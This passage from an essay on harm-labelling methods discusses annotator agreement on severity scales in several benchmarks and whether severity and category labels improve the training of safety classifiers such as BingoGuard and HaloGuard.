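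Car manufacturers' safety engineers already divide the question into three ratings: how often a dangerous situation will arise, how badly it could injure someone and how easily people could avoid the injury. For *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark built from such assessments, two engineers practised with the definitions and then independently reviewed each case. They agreed on about 90% of the labels, and a senior colleague settled the rest. But they were reviewing other engineers' assessments, which is easier than making their own. *Beyond Truth Discovery* (2026) also uses separate labels for false claims during disasters, one for whether people would believe the claim and one for whether it would do harm. It reports high agreement on the harm labels.

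Splitting a rating into several scales doesn't guarantee better agreement. The annotators in *DisaBench* agreed less on the three specific scales than on the general rating of harmfulness. A clear definition may matter more than the number of scales. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians used a single nine-point scale to rate both whether a medical recommendation was appropriate and how much harm it could do. They were told to consider only medical harm to the patient and to ignore costs. Their ratings were identical or nearly identical 84% of the time, and they agreed on whether a recommendation was appropriate 95.5% of the time. Showing that splitting reduces noise would require testing a split scale and a single one on the same items, and I know of no study that has done this.

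### Training on both kinds of label

A developer can train one network to predict both a reliable category label and a noisy consequence label. The knee-pain network, for example, predicted both patients' pain and 19 features that radiologists score. The category labels help the network learn to recognise objects, which should also make noise in the consequence labels less harmful. The error bound that Natarajan and colleagues proved grows with the flexibility of the model, so noisy labels do less damage if they are used only to train a small final stage on features the network has already learned.

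Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *BingoGuard*. They trained a language model to rate the severity of harmful chatbot answers on a five-level scale, with written definitions for each topic. The model had an F1 of 69.3 when trained on 2,600 severity examples alone. Adding about 52,000 examples labelled "safe" or "unsafe", with a topic for the unsafe ones, raised this to 78.4.

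The gain is large, but it may come more from the quantity of data than from the topics, since the second model saw about 20 times as many examples. There was also no similar gain in the other direction. Without the severity examples, the model told safe answers from unsafe ones about as well, scoring 84.5 instead of 84.1 on public benchmarks and 78.9 instead of 79.2 on the researchers' own test. This experiment doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that severity levels significantly improve detection.

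Categories can also help without being a training target. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier whose developers used a detailed list of harms to generate its training messages. They used the list to ensure that they covered each kind of harm and wrote harmless messages that closely resembled the harmful ones. But the classifier learned only "harmful" or "harmless", partly because people and models make more mistakes when choosing between fine categories.

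For road hazards, a developer could use a list of objects in the same way, to make sure the photographs include both harmful and harmless examples of each.
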